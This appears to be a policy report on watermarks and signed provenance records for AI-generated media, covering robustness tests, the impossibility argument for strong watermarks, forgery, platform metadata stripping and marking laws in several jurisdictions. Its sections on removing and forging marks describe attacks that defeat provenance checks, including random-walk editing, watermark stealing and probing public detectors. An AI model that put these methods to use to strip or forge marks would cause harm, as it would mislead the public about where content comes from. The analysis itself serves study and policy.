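The results depend heavily on who altered the content and why. The most favourable come from Google's own test, which covered everyday edits and no deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 edits, including cropping, filters, added text and compression, to 10,000 photographs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the partner version of SynthID detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each edit varied at random and 99.72% when every edit was at full strength. The best rival detected 90.6% and 83.4%. Google chose the edits and trains its mark on a wide range of similar ones, which probably widened the gap.

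*Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, closely resembled the music industry's challenge of 2000. Contestants received watermarked pictures and had to make the marks undetectable without spoiling the pictures. They knew which kind of watermark they faced in one track but not in the other. The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in each track removed the marks from more than 89% of the pictures while keeping their quality high, and the winning team reported 95.7%.

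The music challenge ended in a dispute over whether the altered songs still sounded good enough. The organisers of the 2024 contest reduced that problem by scoring image quality automatically, giving contestants immediate feedback and having people check the final rankings. The contest showed that skilled teams can beat several good watermarks within months, even without knowing their design. It tested marks from published research but not Google's SynthID, which may be harder to beat.

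Ordinary technology may damage audio watermarks. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested four published audio watermarks against 20 distortions, using music, speech and environmental recordings. Five expert listeners helped separate changes that nobody would notice from ones that were audible but acceptable. On undistorted recordings, the detectors recovered the whole hidden message at least 96% of the time.

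Neural compression, in which a neural network shrinks a recording and rebuilds it on playback, was the hardest distortion for the marks to survive. None of the four yielded a complete message after compression with one such system, Descript Audio Codec. After compression with another, Encodec, only AudioSeal still worked, and its message was recovered 65% of the time under the harsher settings. AudioSeal's own design borrows from Encodec. The researchers then retrained two of the marks on the same distortions. This fixed some failures, including AudioSeal's complete failure against an inaudible change, but Descript still destroyed every message.

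Özer and colleagues expect this because a good audio mark hides in the part of a recording that people cannot hear, and a good compression system discards that part. They predict that if both keep improving, compression will remove the marks, partly because it is usually applied last. The test measured recovery of a hidden message, which is harder than detecting that a mark is present, and it did not include SynthID's audio mark.

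In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed pictures from Meta's own image generator once they had been cropped, Constantin reports. The fault could lie in the mark or the checker, but either way the user gets a wrong answer, and cropping is one of the most common ways people edit pictures. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's tests of textGrain showed that editing can weaken the mark and that short passages are harder to detect. OpenAI also says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as Google's, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

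### The case that no strong mark is possible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, a strong watermark cannot exist. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. The proof assumes that the attacker needs only an output of similar quality, which may differ in content from the original. A cheating student, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade.

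The argument assumes a low false alarm rate, which any useful detector must have. If the detector rarely flags text unrelated to the key, then most good answers to a prompt must count as unmarked. The remaining question is whether an attacker can find one of them.

The next premise is that the attacker can judge quality. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, so a model that can produce good essays can also grade them. They conceded in 2023 that asking a model for a grade worked for text but not yet for pictures or sound. Gowal and colleagues' trouble with automatic quality measures suggests that the premise still did not fully hold for pictures in 2025. But it becomes more likely to hold as models improve, so its current weakness is a poor foundation for a long-lived defence.

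The remaining premise is that the attacker can alter an output slightly with a reasonable chance of keeping its quality, and that a long enough series of such changes can lead from one good answer to any other. If so, the attacker can end up with an answer that no longer depends on the key, and the detector will flag it no more often than unmarked text. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

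One objection is that some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to an equation, so an attacker has no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer cannot carry a mark either, because marking also depends on having many good answers to choose from. A better objection is that an attack may need too many changes to be practical. Under the theorem, an attack is efficient if a moderate number of changes is enough, but that number could be large for a long report or a detailed picture. Google relies on this difficulty, since it aims only to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale.

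Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text marks, using a small open model from Meta. Average z-scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the level that unmarked text exceeds 5% of the time. With GPT-4 as judge, the average preference for the marked originals was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average covers only the attacks that succeeded.

The proof also weakens Moulin's answer to Herley, which stressed secret keys. A secret key is not enough to protect a watermark in AI output, because the theorem holds even when the attacker never learns the key. Moulin's answer still applies to attackers who can alter a file only a little, a case the theorem does not cover. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are worth having because they can keep AI text out of training data, track an exact passage or picture, and make cheating less convenient.

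### Forged marks

A forger adds a company's watermark to something the company never made, perhaps to blame it for an offensive picture or to pass off a real photograph as fake. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported that an attacker spending less than $50 could forge or remove leading text watermarks with an average success rate above 80%.

Google ties each picture's watermark to its content, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored record of one the company's models produced. Storing records of billions of pictures is expensive, and chance matches become more common as the database grows, so a company would eventually have to delete old records.

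A genuine mark can also mislead. Google's detector reports that an item "was made or edited with Google AI", so a real photograph lightly retouched with its tools can get the same result as an invented scene. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the pictured event is invented.

### Open-weight models

The discussion so far applies to models that the company runs itself. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own machine and control the software that adds the mark. For pictures, the mark may be added in a separate step after generation, which the user can skip, while for text it is added by the code that picks the next word, which the user can replace. Google's free text-marking software helps developers who want to mark their output, but nobody else has to use it.

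Researchers have tried to build marks into a model's weights, so that there is no separate marking step to skip. This stops casual users from avoiding the mark, but nothing in the published file can prevent someone from training the weights further, which may remove it. When the marking software is public, anyone can study how the mark works, so Gowal and colleagues consider it futile to try to prevent removal and worry more about forgery. They also warn that publishing one version of a watermark could help attackers against similar versions that the company keeps private.

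Most people who want unmarked output will not need Zhang and colleagues' sophisticated attack, because they can use a model that never adds a mark.

### How AI marks compare with the older schemes

The nearest precedent for image marks is the printer dots, which also take nothing away from ordinary customers, so companies had little commercial reason to refuse either. Text marks look more like the detectors in music players, because they leave some customers worse off and those customers can switch. The bargain rule would predict OpenAI's delay, followed by a launch limited at first to where the law requires it.

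AI watermarks differ from printer marks in coverage. A few manufacturers made nearly all colour laser printers, and a buyer could not easily build one. Open-weight models are more like the personal computers that made the law on digital tape ineffective. They do the same job without the mark, and they were already common before most companies began marking. More SynthID partners will increase coverage among commercial services but cannot close the gap left by open-weight models.

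When several companies share one family of marks, a single detector can check all their output, which is more useful than several narrow detectors. But a class break, an attack that defeats every mark in the family, would then affect all the companies. Google could update the detector but could not change the marks already in circulation. Opening the detector to the public raises the chance of such a break while making the marks useful to far more people.

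Like the printer dots, AI marks should work best on people who are not trying to hide anything. Platforms can already use them to label millions of casually shared pictures. But a voter who finds no mark in a suspicious video learns very little, because the video could be a real recording, a fake from an unmarked model, or a fake whose maker removed the mark.

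## Signed records of origin for photographs and AI output

A signed record of origin can hold far more information than a watermark, including the device, the time and every edit. Camera makers can use it to vouch for real photographs, and AI companies can use it to disclose what their models made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which runs the leading standard, calls its records Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021.

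### One photograph from camera to reader

When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes a list of statements about the picture. Two of these are compulsory, according to C2PA (2025), a guide by the coalition's engineers. One lists what the signer did to the file, such as "created". The other ties the record to that one file with a hash, a short number computed from the file's data that changes if anyone alters the data.

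The camera gathers the statements into a claim C and signs it with a private key k:

s = Sign(k, C)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vets signers, issues a certificate linking that key to the maker's product.

A picture editor then crops the photograph. Cropping changes the hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches the new file. If the editing software supports the standard, it checks the camera's record, stores the result of the check and keeps the old record inside a new one as an "ingredient". It then adds the statement "edited", computes a new hash and signs the new record with its own key.

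When a reader opens the cropped picture in a checking tool, the tool recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's list of trusted authorities. The signer can also ask a time-stamping service to confirm that the signature existed by a certain time, so that the tool can still accept it after the certificate expires.

A genuine picture can stop passing verification over time. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of a standard for signed records of origin, describes a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. American election officials must keep records for longer than that, 22 months.

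### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature with a trusted certificate shows that someone with access to the signing key vouched for the statements, and that nobody has since altered them or the protected parts of the file. C2PA states that its records do not establish whether the statements are true. If a photographer points a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-made picture, the result is a genuine photograph of a screen, with a valid record. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect such photographs by checking that the subject was three-dimensional, though as of December 2026 the service covers only still pictures.

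A signer can also omit that AI made a picture, because the standard does not require anyone to disclose it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, made 500 AI pictures that carried both a detectable AI watermark and a valid record mentioning only human editing. Each check passed when run alone. The researchers signed with a certificate they made themselves, so a tool that consulted the trust list would have warned that it did not recognise the signer. A trusted signer could omit the same fact without any warning. By comparing the record with the watermark, the researchers classified all 3,500 of their test images correctly, but they knew of no checking service that did this.

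### Who issues records

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. In May 2026, Canon began offering a system for two professional models to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Sony has opened its checking service to individual photographers, who pay for a licence (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).

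Samsung added records of origin to its Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025, in a form that PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) called "extremely misguided". Google went further that autumn, when Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 camera app would sign every photo.

Adobe Photoshop writes records of edits. OpenAI and Google attach records to AI pictures and videos, but many smaller developers do not. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels.

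### What happens on social media

Most people see pictures and videos on platforms that process every upload, which usually removes the records. In October 2025, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms after confirming that it carried a record. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open, and it called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI. One clip is a tiny sample, but the result makes it unlikely that most platforms were preserving records at the time.

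Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

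Nobody in these tests tried to hide where the content came from. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced many of the misses to incompatible formats. Meta's tool marked its output with an older kind of photo metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. Instagram apparently read only that kind. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. LinkedIn therefore recognised Google's and OpenAI's output, and Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's, which would explain why both scored two-thirds. Their scores depend on which tools the tester chooses. Agreement on a format would be enough to raise the scores, without better technology.

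Cost may also explain why platforms fail to keep these records. Platforms re-encode pictures to save space, which breaks the hash, and the software engineer Goedecke estimates that a record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, records for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes, which a large platform can easily store. Sending the record with every view would cost more, but the platform could send it only to people who ask. Low priority seems a better explanation, since a platform gains little by telling users that a popular clip is artificial.

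By late 2026 some platforms were turning to other methods. Hutchinson (2026) reports that X was testing automatic detection in November (*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*) and that Instagram put more of the responsibility on creators in December (*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

Relying on advertisers to disclose AI use has worked poorly. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company flagged about one in 11 ad files as containing AI media, which implies that it checked roughly 37,000. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the files without AI media, about 340 of the 3,379 flags would be wrong, but some 3,000 files would still contain undisclosed AI media.

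### The Nikon revocation

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the signing function. Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon then told owners that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued and that the records on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

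This kind of revocation could in principle do more than revoking leaked disc keys, which protected only discs pressed afterwards. A checking tool examines a picture each time someone opens it, so it can reject a forgery already in circulation. The revocation also didn't require anyone to replace a camera.

But a camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could go on signing. Nikon also didn't control the verification tools, which could check for revoked certificates but didn't by default. Horshack's forgeries failed verification when the check was switched on. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and found that more than six months later Adobe's tool still reported the forged picture's signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

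Better tools would not have solved everything, because the forged and honest pictures both had valid signatures from the same model of camera, and no tool could tell them apart. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group led by Adobe that promotes the standard, explains that a time stamp lets a tool accept a signature made before the certificate was revoked. That rule works for a stolen key if the owner knows when it was stolen. The Nikon flaw had been there since the launch, so tools following the rule would have accepted the early forgeries. Nikon rejected everything, and honest photographers lost their proof. A year later the service was still switched off, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

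Google has had a problem similar to Nikon's. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-made picture with a valid record certifying it as a photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has C2PA's highest security rating. Buchanan argued that nobody could realistically patch the weakness.

The next month Apple announced Reference Image, a rival design for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA systems sign a picture only after the phone's software has processed it, so anyone who controls the software can substitute another picture. In Apple's optional mode, the sensor itself signs the pixels as it captures them, and Apple's servers turn them into a viewable picture. Time stamps from before and after the shot give the earliest and latest times it could have been taken. Apple can also revoke a fraudulent picture without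 learning who took it. The design should stop substitution inside the phone, but developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the old problem that someone can photograph a fake picture on a screen.

### Records that may identify a photographer

Printer dots could expose an anonymous author with little more than a serial number and a date. A signed record can contain much more. Nikon's manual lists the camera, the date and time, and the photographer as contents of its record. Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report, that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes people losing control of personal data.

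The people most at risk from signed records of origin are often those with the most to gain from them. Someone who films an abuse by soldiers needs others to believe the video but needs the soldiers not to know who filmed it. Sam Gregory directs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that began building tools for verifiable video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes Apple's feature for that reason but lists questions Apple has yet to answer.

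C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out the principle that creators should control what goes into a record. The coalition has also moved personal identity out of the core standard. A record without a name can still identify a camera's owner, because two pictures signed with the same certificate evidently came from the same camera, and one of them may be on the owner's public page. Google therefore uses a new certificate for every Pixel 10 photo. Apple likewise promises that outsiders cannot tell whether two reference images came from one phone.

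Some of the standard's privacy choices have weakened its security. Golaszewski and colleagues report that C2PA made revocation checks optional because a tool that asks an authority about a certificate reveals something about what its user is viewing. C2PA also lets signers leave some data unprotected so that people can delete a location later. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro picture, and an approved tool displayed the false location without a warning. They argue that C2PA doesn't need to trade security for privacy, since a tool could download a general list of revoked certificates without naming the one it is checking, and extra signatures could permit deletions but not changes. Google and C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions, though the April 2026 version of the standard added none. One of the team, Neal Krawetz, was already a prominent critic of C2PA, but others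 can easily check the contradictory results from public tools.

Kaye and Dixon warn that people may trust a file less if it has no signed record. If nearly every genuine photo had a record, a witness who removed the record from a photo for safety would look like a forger.

### Reattaching a lost record

C2PA pairs records with watermarks so that stripped records can be recovered. The signer hides an identifier in the picture and stores a copy of the record in an online database. If a platform removes the record, a tool can read the identifier and fetch the copy. If there is no watermark, the tool can compute a fingerprint from the picture and search for a near match, but C2PA recommends that a person review those results because the tool can confuse similar pictures.

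*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of methods for verifying images, favours this combination. The combination solves the problem of lost records, but the records can still contain false statements. Someone must also run the database for as long as the pictures matter, and that operator decides what information to keep about the people who took them.

### How signed records compare with the older schemes

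The bargain rule explains most of the pattern. Camera makers can sell signing to newsrooms, and AI companies can attach records at little cost. The scheme needs platforms' cooperation but offers them little in return, as the record labels' schemes did with the companies that made music players. Google and Meta sit on C2PA's steering committee, but membership did not oblige them to show the records on YouTube or Instagram.

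Billions of unsigned pictures, and cameras that don't sign them, also existed before the scheme began. People can share an unsigned picture as easily as a signed one, so a missing record is still very weak evidence about where a picture came from.

Signed records have a clear advantage over disc encryption and watermarks because the tool that checks them contains no secret, so C2PA can give it to everyone. The secret signing key is in the camera, which a forger can buy. One flaw can discredit every camera of that model, and recovery depends on tools that check whether a certificate has been revoked.

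Signed records of origin are most likely to work where both the signer and the reader want the record to survive. A newspaper, for example, can require its photographers to use signing cameras, keep the files away from software that strips the records, and call the photographer when a picture looks wrong.

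## Laws that require AI output to be marked

Newspapers keep signed records on their photographs because they benefit from them. AI companies and social media platforms benefit much less from marking content, so governments have started to require marking. The EU, California, China, India and South Korea all have laws on marking, which differ mainly in whom they bind and whether anyone must preserve a mark after the content leaves the company that made it.

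### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Under Article 50(2), providers, the companies that offer an AI system, must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text it generates, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. Under Article 50(4), deployers, the businesses and professionals who use the system, must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. For example, if an advertising agency makes a fake video of a politician, the agency must label it and the company behind the video generator must put the machine-readable mark in it. A private person who makes the same video for fun does not have to do either.

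The Act does not prescribe a marking technology. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take its cost into account. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes the main exemptions. Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The law firm notes that nobody has settled when removing a blemish or sharpening a photograph becomes manipulation. Deployers need not label text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) explains that this exception removes only the visible label, and the provider must still put a hidden mark in the text.

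The European Commission's final guidelines of July 2026 widened the exemptions. According to the law firm Reed Smith, providers do not have to mark translations, source code, short outputs or material that passes only between machines. They can also leave output unmarked if it is meant only for use inside a company, the system runs in a controlled environment and safeguards prevent misuse. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require social media companies, which strip most signed records, to preserve them.

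The duties began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the hidden mark. Deployers got no extra time. A company that breaks either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, corrects earlier reports that put the maximum at 7%. The 7% maximum applies to breaches of a ban on AI-made non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect the same day.

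### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on what makes a good mark, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements for content that spreads online. Signatories therefore add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to pictures, sound, video and text in formats such as PDF. The watermark should survive when a platform strips the metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark.

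Text of 200 tokens or fewer, roughly 150 words, needs no watermark. The threshold became part of a public dispute in August, after Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text. Critics argued that influencing word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Google's trial with Gemini users supports this claim, although it tested only Google's method. Anthropic also says its mark cannot identify a user or a conversation, which makes it different from the printer dots.

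Signatories must provide a free detector, and the public must be able to use it if the public may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Signatories can limit access to text detectors to verified experts such as journalists and researchers, because a doubtful result could mislead everyone else. A company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one can read old marks, and one that shuts down its detector without a replacement must hand it to the authorities. The schemes of the 1990s had no equivalent.

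An attacker can use a public detector to test whether a mark is gone, so Bontcheva and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests to slow attackers down. Their privacy rules make another defence harder. A company must delete each uploaded file as soon as it has checked it, so it cannot search past uploads for a series of slightly altered copies of one picture, which is the typical trace of such testing. It can keep traffic logs for security, but from those it could tell only that someone was making many requests.

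Under the code, marks should survive cropping, compression, translation, printing and scanning, and being photographed or filmed off a screen, and signatories must also test them against deliberate attacks. But the code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, and each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones. A signatory whose audio mark is erased by neural compression would not necessarily be in breach, because robustness too is required only as far as it is technically feasible.

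Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common way of sending queries, a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable. Google's detection site already detects marks from several companies, so a shared detector partly exists.

The code's rules on removing marks are much weaker than section 1201. Signatories may not sell or advertise tools for stripping the marks, and their terms of use must forbid customers from tampering with the metadata. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. Article 50 does not stop an unrelated company from selling a removal tool.

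### Who signed, and who enforces

The European Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so the next day. Signing does not prove compliance, but Reed Smith reports that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code and that authorities may reduce a signatory's fine. Companies that choose their own method must show that it is adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess each case individually.

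By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission's published list has 103 names under the section for providers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Many of the others are small firms. The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, DeepSeek or Alibaba. They may still mark their output, and Apple is joining Google's SynthID. Article 50 still binds them all if they offer generators in the EU.

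Signing required little new work from the largest companies, because Google and OpenAI already used both layers for pictures. Meta has committed to the code, which only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, so Meta could follow it fully as an AI company and still score badly as a platform. Instagram did worst in Indicator's 2026 test of platform labels, although Meta's policy of labelling AI content dates from February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

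Enforcement has barely begun. Member states were supposed to name a single contact point for supervision by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Poland's AI enforcement office opened on 28 October 2026, and 凤凰网 calls it the first national one in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them. The Commission's AI Office gained sole authority over some systems in August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026, which is unsurprising four months after the duty began and days after the grace period ended.

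### California

California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942 of 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems are available in the state and have more than a million monthly users. It covers pictures, video and sound, but not text. The company must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The company must also give users the option to add a visible label and provide a free detection tool. Products that offer only games, television, films or similar material not made by users are exempt.

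The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. State, city and county lawyers can sue to collect it. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company with a million users. The law does not forbid ordinary people from removing the disclosure, but a company that learns that a licensee has disabled the marking must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

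Assembly Bill 853, signed in October 2025, moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also set later dates for three more groups:

- From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it out.
- From the same day, websites that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that does not add the required disclosures.
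- From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and audio recorders must include a hidden disclosure by default, where technically feasible, and let the user decide whether to keep it.

The duty on platforms addresses the stripping of records that The Washington Post's test found. The duty on download sites is the most direct attempt in these laws to cover open-weight models, but it cannot stop someone from switching off the marking after downloading a model.

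Federal opposition seriously threatens the law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override them. Neither step by itself suspends a state law. The FCC may also lack the authority to set such a standard, as it lacked the authority to require the broadcast flag.

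Private suits may be the greater danger to the platform duty. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a different California law, which would have made large platforms block deceptive election deepfakes, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post. Platforms could make the same argument against the duty to show data already attached to a file, though that is a lighter burden than judging whether a video deceives voters.

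### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures, issued by four government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national technical standard. Services that generate content for the public must add a visible or audible label to material that could mislead people. They must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the item. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks, which are harder to lose than metadata labels.

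China's labelling measures also put duties on platforms, users and app stores. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. People who post AI content must declare it, and app stores must ask developers about labelling before listing an app.

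At a user's request, a provider may supply a copy without the visible label if it makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months. The measures ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. This is the broadest removal ban of the five regimes. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws. Regulators have acted against individual users' accounts that posted unlabelled AI content, as well as against AI companies.

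India amended its rules for internet intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or images must label them prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Routine editing is exempt. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answer by technical means. A company that fails to meet these requirements can lose its legal protection against liability for its users' posts, which may cost it more than a fixed fine.

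South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires AI businesses to tell users that generative AI made an output, and to do so clearly when the output could be mistaken for real. The requirement does not apply to people who only use the tools. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

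### How the new duties compare with earlier mandates

| Law | Marks already in use? | Who is left out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Widely for pictures, barely for text | Private users, platforms, makers of models that are not complete systems | National authorities and the AI Office; companies test their own marks |
| California | Widely for pictures | Companies with fewer users, all text | Government lawyers |
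| China | Visible labels and metadata, yes | Services not offered to the public | Regulators, platforms and app stores |
| Digital audio tape, 1992 | No | Computers | Record companies, by suing |
| Video recorders, 1998 | Yes | Digital devices | Film studios, by suing |

For pictures, the new laws resemble the video recorder rule more than the tape rule. The largest companies were already marking pictures, so the laws mainly keep them from stopping. Text is different. OpenAI introduced its long-delayed text watermark first in the EU, where the law required it, so the legal duty, rather than prior use, can explain that launch.

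The new laws look most like the tape law in their coverage. The Commission's guidelines keep complete open-source systems within Article 50 but exclude components such as a model's weights. The law firm William Fry notes that the duty to mark applies to the system, while makers of the underlying general-purpose models are only encouraged to build marking in. A hobbyist can therefore download weights from a company that has no duty to mark and run them with software that adds no mark, which is the same kind of gap that home computers left in the tape law.

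A provider based outside the EU must comply if it offers its system there, but Reed Smith reports that incidental or unauthorised use in the EU does not by itself trigger the duty. The duty is also hard to enforce abroad, because a small foreign site with no European office, staff or bank account has little to fear from a fine. The 1992 and 1998 laws were easier to enforce against foreign companies, since recorders had to pass through customs and shops.

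DLA Piper compares the EU's rules with hallmarks on silver, which England has used for almost seven centuries. The differences between the two schemes are more useful than the similarities. An independent assay office tests the silver and strikes the mark, whereas an AI company marks its own output and chooses its own tests. A hallmark also raises the price of the silver, so every later owner has a reason to keep it. An AI mark may instead make content less valuable. According to Uuk's newsletter, Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. If so, creators and platforms both lose by preserving the mark, and the law has to work against their interests.

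### Does partial marking inform people or mislead them?

These laws can be useful even if they don't catch everyone who sets out to deceive. Most AI content comes from people who use a popular service and make no effort to hide its origin, and printer dots have been useful against such people. If the main services mark their output and platforms read the marks, viewers can learn where an ordinary picture came from, and researchers can make the measurements that Susser and colleagues propose.

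Critics answer that a mark on some fakes makes the others more convincing. Psychologists led by Gordon Pennycook found evidence for a similar effect in 2020. When they put warnings on some false news headlines, readers became slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. The effect disappeared when they also labelled true headlines as verified. The result may not carry over exactly to AI marks, because videos differ from headlines and "made with AI" doesn't mean "false". Still, it suggests that marking genuine photographs, as California will ask of camera makers, could partly offset the problem.

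A calculation shows why both sides can be right. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 pictures in an ordinary feed come from AI, and 90% of those carry a readable mark. Of the 640 unmarked pictures, 40 come from AI, or about 6%, so a viewer who trusts an unmarked picture is usually right. Now suppose that half of 1,000 suspicious videos from an election campaign are fake, and that only 20% of the fakes carry a mark because their makers have avoided marking them. Of the 900 unmarked videos, 400 are fake, or about 44%. A missing mark lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 50% to 44%, but a viewer used to the ordinary feed may still find it reassuring.

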